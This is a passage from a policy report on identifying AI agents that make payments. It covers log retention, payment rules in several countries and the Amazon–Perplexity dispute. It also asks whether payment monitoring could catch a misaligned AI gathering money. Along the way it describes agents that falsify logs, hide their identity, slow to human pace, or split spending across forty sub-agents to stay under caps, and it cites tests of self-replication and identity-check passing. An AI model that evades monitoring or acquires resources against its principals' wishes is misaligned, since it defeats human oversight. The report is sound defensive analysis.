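Six months may also be too short. Suppose the log of the server rental did fall under the Act, and a victim discovered the fake invoices in September. The deployer could have deleted the January entries in July. The bank must keep its payment records for years, so the police could still find out who paid, but not what that person had told the agent to do. Keeping the logs of large or unusual payments for as long as the bank keeps its records would close this gap without requiring deployers to store every conversation for years.

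### Who may read the logs, and whether to believe them

A deployer's log can contain a customer's private messages, passwords and business plans along with the one purchase the police are investigating. *Who Owns This Agent?* addresses this by having the model company run the search. The police submit the text and the time, and the company returns only the matching sessions. The company also limits the number of requests and records them for auditors.

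The EU's AI Office has wider powers over the companies it supervises directly. It can inspect their premises, copy their records and order them to preserve data. But it may use what it collects only for the AI Act's purposes, so the police in the invoice case would probably need their own legal order.

Whoever obtains the log must decide how far to trust it, because the deployer wrote it and may be liable for what it shows. *An Economy of AI Agents* adds that agents might erase or falsify their records if nobody builds systems to prevent it. A deployer could send a hash of each day's log to an outside party so that any later change could be detected. This would not expose an entry that was false from the start, so investigators would still have to compare the log with the merchant's and bank's records. An agent should also not be able to write to the only copy of its own log.

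## What do regulators require so far?

As of December 2026, no payment rule in the United States or Britain appears to require firms to find out whether an AI agent is making a payment. The binding rules in both countries concern the customer. A bank must know who holds an account and, in Britain, must usually check that the holder approved a payment. EU payment law takes the same approach. Some other country may have gone further, but Hong Kong and Singapore, which have both worked on the problem, have relied on tests and voluntary guidance.

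The British government has been the most explicit about the gap. In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (July 2026), the Treasury wrote that the country's main payment regulations "were designed before the development of AI" and asked whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change.

| Measure | Binding in December 2026? | Whom it identifies |
|---|---|---|
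| US customer identification rules for banks | Yes | The customer |
| US customer identification rule for stablecoin issuers | No, proposed in June 2026 | Customers who deal directly with the issuer |
| Customer authentication in the EU and UK | Yes | The customer |
| British regulator's guidance on agents | Firms' existing duties are, but the guidance sets no method for recognising agents | The agent, in whatever way the firm chooses |
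| Review of British payment law | No, a consultation | Not yet decided |
| US standards work on agent identity | No, voluntary | The agent |
| Hong Kong's KYA tests | No | The agent |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | No, voluntary | The agent, mainly within the organisation that uses it |
| International standard on payment transfers | Only through national law | The payer and the payee |

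### The American proposal for stablecoin issuers

An identity rule would make the most difference for stablecoins in self-custodied wallets. In 2025, the US Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which will treat licensed issuers of payment stablecoins as financial institutions under the country's main anti-money-laundering law. *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026) proposes how these issuers should identify their customers. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, issued it on 22 June with the four federal agencies that supervise banks and credit unions.

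Stablecoin issuers currently count as money transmitters, which have lighter duties than banks. They must collect identifying information when they transmit more than $3,000, and verify it in some cases. An agent's one-cent purchase of a price list falls far below that threshold.

Under the proposal, an issuer would have to collect a customer's name, date of birth (or of formation, for a company), physical address and identification number before opening any account. It would then have to verify enough of this to form a reasonable belief that it knew who the customer was. Post office boxes and virtual offices would not count as physical addresses, which could make it harder for a shell company with only a forwarding address to open an account. The required information does not include whether software will control the account, or which software.

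An agent also could not be the customer, because the proposal defines a customer as a person who opens an account, and FinCEN's existing definition of a person covers individuals, companies and other entities with legal personality. When an individual opens an account for a minor, or for a club that is not a legal person, that individual is the customer. The agencies don't discuss AI agents in that provision, but under the same approach, a developer or principal who opened an account for an agent to use would be the customer.

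The larger limit is that the duty covers only direct dealings with the issuer. Suppose a developer gives an agent some stablecoins to buy the price list.

| What happens | Whom the issuer would have to identify |
|---|---|
| The developer buys the stablecoins directly from the issuer | The developer |
| The issuer holds the wallet or its private keys for the developer | The developer |
| The developer buys the stablecoins on an exchange and moves them to a self-custodied wallet | Not the developer, though the exchange may itself be the issuer's customer |
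| The agent pays the data provider from that wallet | Nobody |
| The data provider redeems the stablecoins with the issuer | Probably the data provider |

Most payments that agents make through x402 would therefore fall outside the rule. FinCEN's examples of activity that does not directly involve the issuer include a person sending stablecoins from a self-custodied wallet to a vendor to buy goods. The issuer is involved in such a payment only through its smart contract, the program on the blockchain that records who holds the coins.

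The agencies explain that the smart contract does not give the issuer the information needed to verify anyone's identity. If every transfer made the parties customers, issuers would have to identify stablecoin users worldwide. The agencies think this would be "nearly impossible" and might cripple the industry, though they asked for comments on that judgment. They hold this view even though they list scams, drug trafficking, sanctions evasion and North Korean hacking among the crimes in which people have used stablecoins.

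Many issuers also have few direct customers, mainly exchanges and other large companies that buy and redeem coins and pass them on to everyone else. An investigator who started from an agent's wallet would usually have to trace the coins back to an exchange and ask it for the customer's name. The issuer's new customer records would seldom shorten that search unless the agent's owner had dealt directly with the issuer.

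The GENIUS Act also requires issuers to have the technical ability to carry out lawful orders, such as an order to freeze coins. But someone must first work out which address to freeze, and the proposal would do little to help with that.

The comment period ended on 21 August. According to the law firm Troutman (2026), FinCEN expects the rule to cover about 50 issuers at first. Troutman anticipated a final version in 2027 and said issuers would have 12 months to comply, so the checks may not begin until 2028. The agencies could still change the definition of a customer before then. They asked whether to clarify how the rule treats someone who buys a stablecoin elsewhere and later redeems it with the issuer.

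### Congress, the Federal Reserve and technical standards

Members of Congress have started asking about agents specifically. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026) reports on a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September. Heath Tarbert of Circle, which issues USDC, told the committee that agents need programmable payment systems that operate around the clock. Committee members pressed Circle on what identity controls are necessary when software starts a transaction. Circle has a commercial interest in the answer, because having to identify every wallet holder would remove much of the convenience that attracts developers to stablecoins.

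In *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, Pape (2026) reports that the federal banking agencies spent the year excluding agentic AI from the scope of their guidance, while state attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite. Banks still have to follow the general rules on customer identification and money laundering when an agent makes a payment, but they have no official advice on how those rules apply when the customer isn't involved at the time of the payment.

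Financial officials have at least described the problem. PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that on 16 November officials on opposite sides of the world asked how a financial institution can remain accountable for the agents it deploys, and how it can tell whether a customer's agent has authority to move money. These questions need different solutions because a bank can control and log its own agent, but must rely on a signature, a mandate or the customer's word for information about a customer's agent.

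One of the officials was probably Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, who gave a speech that day titled *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his warning that automated agents may move deposits faster than banks can respond. It also reports that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, described risks from cyberattacks and from reliance on a few technology providers. Neither official announced a rule.

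Barr's example supports identifying agents as well as customers. In a bank run, the bank knows the name of every depositor who is withdrawing money, but it would not know whether ten thousand people had each decided to withdraw or ten thousand copies of one agent had reacted to the same rumour. If each transfer carried a mark identifying the agent, the bank could tell the difference and might then contact the agent's deployer. Customer identification rules can't provide this information, however strictly the bank applies them.

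In February 2026, the cybersecurity centre of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a concept paper on how organisations could identify AI agents, control what they may do and keep records of their actions. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and the project mainly concerns agents that work within an organisation's systems. The project could still matter for payments if banks or card networks adopted the same methods, because agents would then need fewer separate credentials.

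### Authentication in Europe and Britain

EU and British law regulate the moment of payment more closely than the American proposal would. Under a requirement called strong customer authentication, a payment firm must check at least two independent things when a customer starts an electronic payment. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that these must come from different categories: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must generally also be tied to a particular amount and payee.

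This works if an agent finds the $30 book and then asks the buyer to confirm the order, because the buyer sees the shop and the price and approves both with a fingerprint. It works badly if the buyer signed a mandate before the agent found a shop or a price. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, considers the requirement poorly suited to agents that make many transactions for a consumer, since its designers had human-initiated payments in mind.

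The check can also hide an agent. If a buyer gives an agent a password and lets it read text messages, the agent can enter both the password and the code the bank sends. The bank would record a properly authenticated customer and would have followed a binding rule. Unless its fraud system flagged something odd, it would have no sign that software had placed the order.

The law is also unclear about who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Ashurst, also a law firm, expects more refund requests and chargebacks in the near term and advises firms to address liability in their contracts. That would encourage payment firms to keep better evidence of what a customer authorised, but not necessarily to record which agent was acting, since a firm can assign a loss to the customer or the merchant without that information.

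The EU had reached a provisional agreement on new payment legislation by July 2026, according to the UK government. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act are not yet in force.

### What the British regulator expects

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has moved quickly towards specific advice. Its payments priorities in March included considering whether regulation needed to change "to support agentic AI payments". Payment Expert (2026) called this the regulator's most concrete commitment so far, because it had previously preferred to apply existing rules to new technology. In July, the FCA published a review in which Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, predicted that agents would change how people use financial services, according to Pinsent Masons. By October, the regulator was planning a framework to cover agents' identity, delegated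 authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

The guidance followed on 23 November. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. As Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports, firms should prepare for customers who send agents to deal with them. They should work out:

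- how to establish that they are dealing with an agent;
- what the customer has consented to;
- what the agent may do;
- how the customer can get help if something goes wrong.

The first three items make up much of a KYA check. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so.

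This is the closest any of these regulators has come to expecting payment firms to recognise agents, but it leaves the method to the firms. One bank might accept only agents with a Visa or Mastercard signature, while another might add a question to its app and accept the customer's answer without checking it. Both could say that they had considered the matter. A shop that is not a financial firm would not have to consider it at all. An agent that one bank refused could therefore try another, and without a shared identifier the second bank would not know about the refusal.

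The duties behind the guidance are firmer. A financial firm and its senior managers remain responsible for complying with the rules whether they build or buy an AI system. The Consumer Duty, a set of FCA rules on how firms treat retail customers, also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. If an agent kept draining customers' accounts in the same way, a bank that had not tried to detect agents might struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the next case.

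Companies that supply agents may also need the FCA's authorisation. According to Albu, the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that move money, arrange loans or make investments, rather than only provide information. A business can't avoid authorisation by calling itself a technology provider, and the FCA says it will use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without permission.

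Requiring deployers to be authorised could help investigators trace payments, even though it does not identify individual agents. An authorised deployer has a legal name, managers whom the regulator can question and an entry in a public register, so investigators would know whom to ask about a suspicious payment. A person who runs a downloaded model to manage their own money would not need authorisation merely because they used software to do it.

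The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. It will also keep reviewing services that use agents as they change. A product that only compares prices at launch may be able to make payments after an update, and its supplier might then need a permission it didn't need before.

### How British payment law could change

According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), the Treasury's consultation ran until 6 October, and any changes will require further legislation. The UK government has already committed to removing the detailed authentication requirements from the payment regulations so that the FCA can write rules that focus on outcomes. Strong customer authentication has reduced fraud, but the government considers it a burden on customers.

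More flexible rules could make agents either easier or harder to see. The FCA might let a bank accept a signed mandate instead of a fresh fingerprint scan, provided the agent identifies itself. It might also let banks skip checks for payments that look low-risk. An agent that imitated its owner's habits would then face fewer checks than it does today. The consultation proposes neither change, and its question about agents is only two sentences long.

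A separate government proposal could bring something like a mandate to ordinary bank accounts. It would give authorised payment companies a right to set up variable recurring payments, in which the customer agrees in advance to a series of payments of different sizes. The company could lodge a payment mandate with the customer's bank and then start each payment itself.

An AI company could use such an arrangement to let its agent pay household bills. The bank would know the customer and the payment company that lodged the mandate, but it would not know whether a person or an agent had chosen a particular payment unless the rules required the payment company to pass that on. The FCA is due to write many of the detailed rules for these payments, so it could add a field for this before firms build their systems, which would probably cost less than adding one later.

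The British government intends to bring stablecoins issued in Britain under payment law, and may later include those from countries whose rules it recognises. Transfers of other foreign stablecoins would stay outside payment law, although British firms that deal in them could come under the country's new cryptoasset rules. A British agent that paid for data with an American stablecoin could therefore remain outside the payment rules after the reform.

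British payment firms already have one power that could help against a hijacked agent. They can delay certain payments for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying, and need time to contact the customer. It is less clear whether they can do so when a malicious web page tricks the agent without the customer's knowledge. The power concerns fraud, so a firm could not use it merely because an agent was accumulating money.

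### Hong Kong, Singapore and the international standard

Hong Kong has gone further than Britain in one respect, by starting to test KYA controls in payments. PYMNTS reported in August that the tests were meant to show how financial institutions might identify the agents that act for their customers. The tests do not oblige other banks to do the same, but they could supply the practical method that the FCA's guidance lacks.

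Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and applies to agents in general, including those that never handle money. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access, keep people accountable for them and require human approval at important points. It also recommends giving an agent its own identity and tying that identity to someone responsible. An organisation that followed this advice could tell its own agents apart, but outside banks and shops would not automatically see those identities.

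The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets international standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 16, revised in June 2025, requires financial firms to send information about the payer and the payee with a transfer. The payer is the account holder or, if there is no account, the person or company that orders the transfer. A firm can therefore meet the standard by naming an agent's principal, without mentioning the agent. Some companies that sell identity checks nevertheless claim that the recommendation already extends to AI agents.

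The standard also takes effect only when countries write it into their laws, and it places the duty to attach names on the firms that handle a transfer. When an agent pays a data provider directly from one self-custodied wallet to another, no financial firm handles the transfer, so nobody has to attach the names.

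## What if an agent does not identify itself?

Existing rules require firms to identify customers rather than agents, so an agent usually has an identifier only if its deployer or principal chose to add one. The main objection to relying on identifiers for safety is that fraudsters and misaligned AIs gathering money have reason not to use them. Identifiers would therefore miss the cases that matter most, while banks and shops would collect detailed records of people's harmless purchases, such as books.

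Chan and colleagues accepted in their visibility paper that an agent could imitate a human customer. But this objection leaves out cases where an agent and its operator want different things. If an honest company runs a misaligned agent on its own servers, the company's software signs each request regardless of the agent's goals. To pay without an identifier, the agent would have to find another route, such as starting a sub-agent on a different service. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent, so the company might not notice. Even so, the objection is weaker here than for a criminal running a downloaded model or an AI that has already escaped its deployer's control.

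A dangerous agent might also keep its identifier. If registered agents get faster service and higher limits, an agent with long-term aims could gain more by behaving well under its own name than by hiding. Its payments would be on record, but they might all look normal.

### An agent in the customer's own browser

Many harmless agents carry no identifier either, because they work through the customer's ordinary browser or app. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a post on the internet technology blog Educated Guesswork, explains how an "agentic" browser does this. The user types an instruction, and the browser sends it with the contents of the page to an AI model, which usually runs on the model company's servers. The model replies with a step, such as clicking a button, and the browser carries it out.

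The shop therefore receives the agent's requests from the user's own computer. If the agent shares the user's saved passwords and cookies (small files that let a website recognise a logged-in customer), the shop sees the same thing as if the user were clicking. The model company does not need to see the passwords. An agent could buy the $30 book this way without giving the shop or the card issuer an identifier, and without anyone acting dishonestly.

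The problem of unidentified agents is central to *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses that Tom Loosemore, a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, published in August 2026. He writes that some agents in the cloud now sign their requests, while others use a customer's browser, phone apps or operating system and may be indistinguishable from the customer. Bot-detection software can sometimes infer that a visitor is automated, but it can't reliably establish whether the customer authorised the visit. Loosemore therefore advises organisations to treat a valid login as evidence that someone controls the account, not as proof that a human is acting.

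He asks them to prepare for two futures. In one, agents declare themselves and KYA checks can govern what they do. In the "messier" one, the checks cover only agents that volunteer for them or have to use them.

If a bank can't tell software from people, dangerous agents are hard to find by elimination, even if every honest agent carries an identifier. The undeclared agents would be mixed in with a much larger number of human customers. To separate them, the bank would have to ask the humans to prove that they are human, which would reduce their privacy.

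### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The best-known dispute over an undeclared agent is between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser has a built-in agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. In an October 2025 letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), Amazon's lawyers complained that Comet presented itself as Google's Chrome browser. They wrote that Amazon had asked Perplexity in August to identify the agent, and had blocked it when Perplexity refused. They said that within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version of Comet that got past the block.

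According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string (the browser name a visitor reports) that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. The Ninth Circuit, the region's appeals court, paused the order about a week later (Weld, *9th Circ. Pauses Ban On Perplexity Bot's Amazon Shopping*, 2026).

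On 4 August the appeals court set the order aside. The law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer. According to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the judges concluded that the customer does this, using the Assistant as a tool, and worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to criminal charges for using an agent. Amazon tried again and lost on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

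The court did not decide whether a shopping agent must identify itself. It limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in this case, and said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its customer terms of service. Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The case is now back before the district court.

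Amazon argues for identification partly on security grounds. Kaba's letter cites reports that attackers could redirect Comet with hidden instructions. If Amazon can't tell which sessions involve Comet, it can't restrict them when someone discovers a new weakness. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

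Amazon also has commercial reasons. An agent can ignore the products that sellers pay Amazon to promote. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports Amazon's complaint that it has to filter out AI traffic before it charges advertisers.

Perplexity called Amazon's reading of the hacking law an "alarming expansion", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Perplexity in court. EFF argues that customers operate the browser and that large companies too often use this law against developers of helpful tools. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026).

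The Educated Guesswork post goes further and defends the disguise itself. Websites often disable features for browsers they don't recognise, so smaller browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave also use Chrome's user-agent string much of the time. The author, who used to work at Mozilla, fears that if a shop could control which software its customers use, it could also forbid ad blockers and sue the companies that build them into browsers.

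Much of the quarrel arises because Amazon wants agents to identify themselves and also wants to decide whether to let them in. Perplexity had an obvious reason not to identify its agent once it knew how Amazon would use the information. The objection about cooperation is therefore too narrow in one respect, because an operator can have reasons to leave out an identifier without having a criminal purpose. This makes a missing identifier weak evidence that an agent is dangerous.

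The case also shows that shops can sometimes recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself. Amazon detected Comet in 2025. In September 2026 it blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, which Amazon says also doesn't identify itself while browsing. People who sent Muse to the shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was breaking Amazon's terms. But Comet and Muse have many users, whose traffic Amazon can study. An agent that one person built for their own use would give a shop far less traffic to study.

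### What services can do without an identifier

Under Loosemore's version of KYA, an organisation checks whatever evidence an agent brings and also limits any action with serious consequences, whoever appears to be taking it. The limits are his answer to agents that do not identify themselves. He recommends spending caps, a fresh "are you sure?" prompt to the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the action.

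Some services could refuse software without an identifier, following the rule "No signature, no entry" in one of the briefing's diagrams. This could work for the data provider that sells price lists to agents for one cent a query, because it expects only software and can turn away every unsigned request. But the provider would lose buyers who chose x402 because they didn't have to register anywhere.

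A shop with human customers can't demand a signature from every visitor, so it has to guess which ones are software. If it guesses wrong, it may turn away a person, perhaps one who relies on assistive software to read the page. Blocking an agent can also take repeated work. Amazon's lawyers wrote that the company had to trace and investigate the activity of Perplexity's Comet browser and build a block, then do so again when Perplexity changed the browser. A limit on unidentified software, such as fewer requests per minute, does less harm when the guess is wrong, but it is also less effective against an agent that can work slowly.

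Services can instead reward agents for identifying themselves. Chan and colleagues suggested offering faster access in their infrastructure paper, and Mastercard already advises shops to skip a security check for certified agents. Such benefits should persuade companies like Perplexity and Meta to identify their agents, provided that doing so doesn't also get the agents blocked. However, they also make a stolen or fraudulently obtained identifier more valuable, because it makes payment easier. Convenience is also unlikely to persuade an operator who expects to be arrested if identified.

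The law could discourage people from using unidentified agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that the person responsible for an agent could be liable for anything done by unregistered copies the agent creates. Registered agents could also have to report any unregistered ones they meet. Liability would give owners a strong reason to control copying, but they might have to pay for the actions of copies they knew nothing about, and someone would first have to trace the copy to its owner. The reporting duty seems less promising, because a registered agent is no better than a bank at recognising software that looks like a customer, and a misaligned agent might not report what it found.

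A bank can ask the customer for fresh approval without knowing whether an agent is involved. Suppose a malicious web page redirects the book-buying agent and it tries to order a $900 phone. If the bank's message reaches the customer, the customer can refuse the payment. This works only if the bank sends the message somewhere the agent can't read it.

Each approval also uses up some of the time that the agent was supposed to save. People who receive many approval requests stop reading them, as Shavit and colleagues warned, and nobody would approve one-cent data purchases one by one. Approval also doesn't help when the principal is the criminal, because the principal will say yes. If an agent pays from a wallet it controls, there is no customer to ask.

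A cap on payments limits losses even if everyone is deceived about who is acting. Suppose a bank allowed each account to send no more than $1,000 a day to new payees. A hijacked agent could take at most $1,000 from an account on the first day, which would give the customer time to see the receipt and complain. But a family that owed a new builder a $4,000 deposit would need four days to pay it, and an agent with access to 20 accounts could still send $20,000 a day. The bank could set the cap lower, but that would delay more honest payments.

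Caps and approvals are the most dependable of these replies because they don't rely on the agent's cooperation. But they limit harm without making agents visible. A bank could use a cap to prevent a large theft and still not know that an agent had attempted it, or that the same agent was trying this at five other banks. This leaves a large part of the problem unsolved for AI governance researchers, who want to find such agents. Loosemore thinks the example of payments shows that the approach can work, not that anyone has solved the problem.

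### How well AI systems pass identity checks

An undeclared agent still needs access to money. If it uses its principal's bank account, the bank at least has the principal's verified name. The problem is more serious if the agent can open an account under a false identity, because an investigator would then find neither the agent nor a real person.

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, introduced RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet. The tasks include passing KYC checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the evaluations. On these, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

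These are combined scores, and AISI doesn't say there how often a model passed an identity check. It reports that the best models were strongest at simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install copies of themselves on new machines and keep access to them. AISI judged at the time that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in a row undetected. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could do this, or that it would try to without being asked.

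*The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of dangers from AI, listed identity checks among the few remaining obstacles to autonomous replication in August 2025. There appears to be no public score from 2026 showing whether they still are. Models have become far more capable since 2025, so that year's results are a better record of how quickly these skills improved than of what the best models can do now. A separate, current score for identity checks from AISI would be useful, because a bank can't tell from a combined score whether its own checks are the weak point.

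An agent that failed every identity check could still try to do without a bank. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper about AI agents that would fund and copy themselves, expects such agents to have great difficulty with traditional banking because they have no legal identity as a person. It therefore assumes that they would receive money in a cryptocurrency wallet and buy computing power and access to AI models from companies that accept cryptocurrency. With no bank to cap the payments, sellers of computing power would have to decide whether to take the money without knowing who was paying.

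## Which measures could warn early of a misaligned AI gathering money?

To give early warning of a misaligned AI that is gathering money, a measure has to pass four tests:

1. A signal exists. Some record looks different when an agent is gathering money for its own ends than when it is doing what its principal asked.
2. Someone receives it. The record reaches a person or a monitoring program that is looking for that difference.
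3. It arrives in time, before the agent has done serious harm.
4. The receiver can act, by pausing the agent, refusing a payment or freezing an account, or can quickly reach someone who can.

Most of the proposals would monitor what agents spend, but an agent that is gathering money has to earn or steal it and then keep it. The signs would be income the principal never asked for, a balance that grows when the agent should be passing the money on, and purchases that make the agent harder to switch off, such as servers for copies of itself. A bank can see income and balances in any account it holds, but a mandate doesn't show either.

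The time available for a warning depends on how the agent gets its money. Bollinger and colleagues point out that human attackers' campaigns take weeks or months, while an AI agent could acquire resources in hours. An agent that earned its money honestly would probably take longer, because customers would have to find it and pay it.

### An identified agent that exceeds its principal's wishes

Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which does honest programming work and rents servers to run copies of itself, works for a small software firm. The firm's mandate allows it to buy "computing services" up to a monthly limit. The deployer signs every request, each payment fits the mandate, and the bank knows the firm.

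The firm could spot warning signs in the server bills, which rise faster than the work does and some of which come from new hosting companies. Gong proposes sorting payments by risk. A cheap data query that the principal has pre-approved could go through automatically. A new counterparty, an unusual amount or a change in a wallet's permissions would go to a human, and a severe anomaly would pause or revoke the agent's authority. The firm would then learn of the first payment to an unfamiliar host and could revoke the mandate the same day.

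The weak point is the person who receives the alert. Bollinger and colleagues found that as agents prove useful, the people in charge of them review their work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. A busy manager who has already approved thirty new suppliers for an agent will probably approve another.

Bollinger and colleagues consider an authorised system that drifts away from what its institution wants to be a more immediate danger than an escaped AI, because it requires only capabilities that AI systems already have. Outsiders can hardly detect the drift while the system uses only what its institution gave it. Once it starts to acquire computing power, network access or financial instruments without permission, it leaves traces elsewhere, and they argue that monitoring should be designed to catch this transition. A payment to an unfamiliar hosting company is one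 such trace. Payment systems can help more in this case than in the other two.

### An undeclared agent in a real customer's account

Suppose a person lets an agent in their browser use their bank login. The agent sells its services on a freelancing site, receives the money in the person's account and spends it on servers. The agent has no identifier or mandate, so the bank can only look for odd behaviour.

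Bollinger and colleagues rate continuous, machine-speed activity as having low value for detection because an agent can easily slow down to a human pace. The experts they interviewed had more confidence in signs of excess, such as an agent doing far more than its task requires or using sophisticated methods for a trivial aim. A bank can't look for these signs because it doesn't know what the agent's task was.

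The account holder can see the agent's payments, because a statement lists them whether or not the agent identified itself. An honest customer has good reason to ask about $300 paid to an unknown hosting company, and can then change the password and call the bank. Ordinary payment alerts may therefore give better warning in this case than anything in the know-your-agent proposals, as long as the bank sends them somewhere the agent can't read or delete them. They would not help if the agent had opened the account under a false identity, because no real customer would receive them.

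### An agent that earns stablecoins

The hardest case is an agent that sells a small service through x402, collects the stablecoins in a wallet whose key it controls, and pays for computing power from the same wallet. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that acquiring cryptocurrency is "virtually indistinguishable" from acquiring resources in general, because cryptocurrency is easy to swap for goods and services. Safety researchers commonly treat acquiring resources as a dangerous capability and a step towards self-replication, so some of their tests check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

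That is a sensible test before release, but it gives no warning afterwards, because anyone can generate a wallet key offline and nothing appears on the blockchain until money moves.

Once money moves, anyone can watch the balance grow. But a misaligned agent's wallet might look just like one used by a small business or a script, and public registries identify only a few of the agents behind such payments. The stablecoin's issuer could freeze the address, and a hosting company could refuse the payment, but the fact that the wallet is earning money gives neither a reason to act.

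| Measure | Identified agent exceeding its principal's wishes | Undeclared agent in a customer's account | Agent earning stablecoins in a self-custodied wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The company behind the agent, but usually not which running copy paid | Nothing | Usually nothing beyond the wallet address |
| KYA check | The principal, and whether each payment fits the mandate | Nothing. The bank knows only the customer | Nothing, unless a seller insists on a check |
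| Registry | Whom to contact about the agent | Nothing | The wallet where the agent gets paid, if its owner listed it |
| Activity log | The agent's instructions and steps, if the deployer keeps them | The model company may have the agent's steps, and the bank has the payments | Public transfers. The agent's steps only if it uses a model company that keeps them |

### Forty sub-agents under a cap

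The numbers in this example are invented. A company gives an agent a mandate to spend up to $500 a month on computing power. The agent starts forty sub-agents, and a badly designed system gives each one a mandate with its own $500 cap. Each sub-agent spends $450 a month. The sub-agents are split evenly among four payment providers, ten at each, and every provider has an alert for when one customer's agents together spend more than $5,000 in a month.

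| What someone adds up | Monthly total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One sub-agent's payments | $450 | Under its own cap |
| All ten sub-agents at one provider | $4,500 | Under the provider's alert |
| All forty, linked to their common principal | $18,000 | 36 times what the company meant to allow |

Every payment is valid, and the $18,000 is visible only when the payments are linked to their common principal. An identifier that named only the deployer would not be enough, because a large deployer might run agents for a million customers. The providers would also have to share their totals or report them to someone who could combine them.

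A running total would also give earlier warning than a monthly report. If the spending is spread evenly over a 30-day month, each sub-agent pays out $15 a day and the forty together pay $600. Someone who kept a running total across the four providers would see it pass $5,000 on the ninth day, while a report at the end of the month would arrive after the agent had spent all $18,000.

A company that had deliberately deployed forty agents would produce the same figures, so the total does not show that anything is wrong. The provider would have to ask the company whether it expected those figures, which works if the agent is deceiving an honest company.

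A better design would make all forty sub-agents draw on the original $500. At $600 a day, they would use it up on the first day, and every later request would fail. These refusals would be a warning as well as a safeguard, because an agent that keeps asking for money it isn't allowed to have is behaving oddly, whatever its reasons. Refusals are easy to overlook because no money moves and nobody complains, but if payment providers reported them to the principal, the company in this example would know within about a day.

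### How financial regulators combine accounts

US regulators already add up accounts in this way for people who trade futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) wants to know if one trader controls a large share of a market, but it can't tell from the totals that exchanges send it each day. In a CFTC example, the customers of a fictitious Firm A hold 2,450 contracts to buy corn. Those contracts could belong to one trader or hundreds, and a trader with a large position at Firm A might have another at a different firm.

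The CFTC therefore collects a second set of data, in which brokers report daily on each trader whose position reaches a set level, from 25 contracts to more than 1,000 depending on the market. When a new account reaches that level, the broker files a form to report who controls the trading and whether the account is related to any other through ownership or control. The CFTC may then require a more detailed form from the trader. Its staff check whether the account belongs to a trader they already know and, if so, combine it with that trader's other accounts. The reported positions usually cover 70% to 90% of a market's open contracts.

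The CFTC also checks brokers' reports against the exchanges' totals. It inquires if a firm holds many times the reporting level but reports few or no large traders, which could mean that someone has split a large position into small ones. A supervisor of payment firms could likewise inquire if a provider handled a lot of agents' money but reported no large principals.

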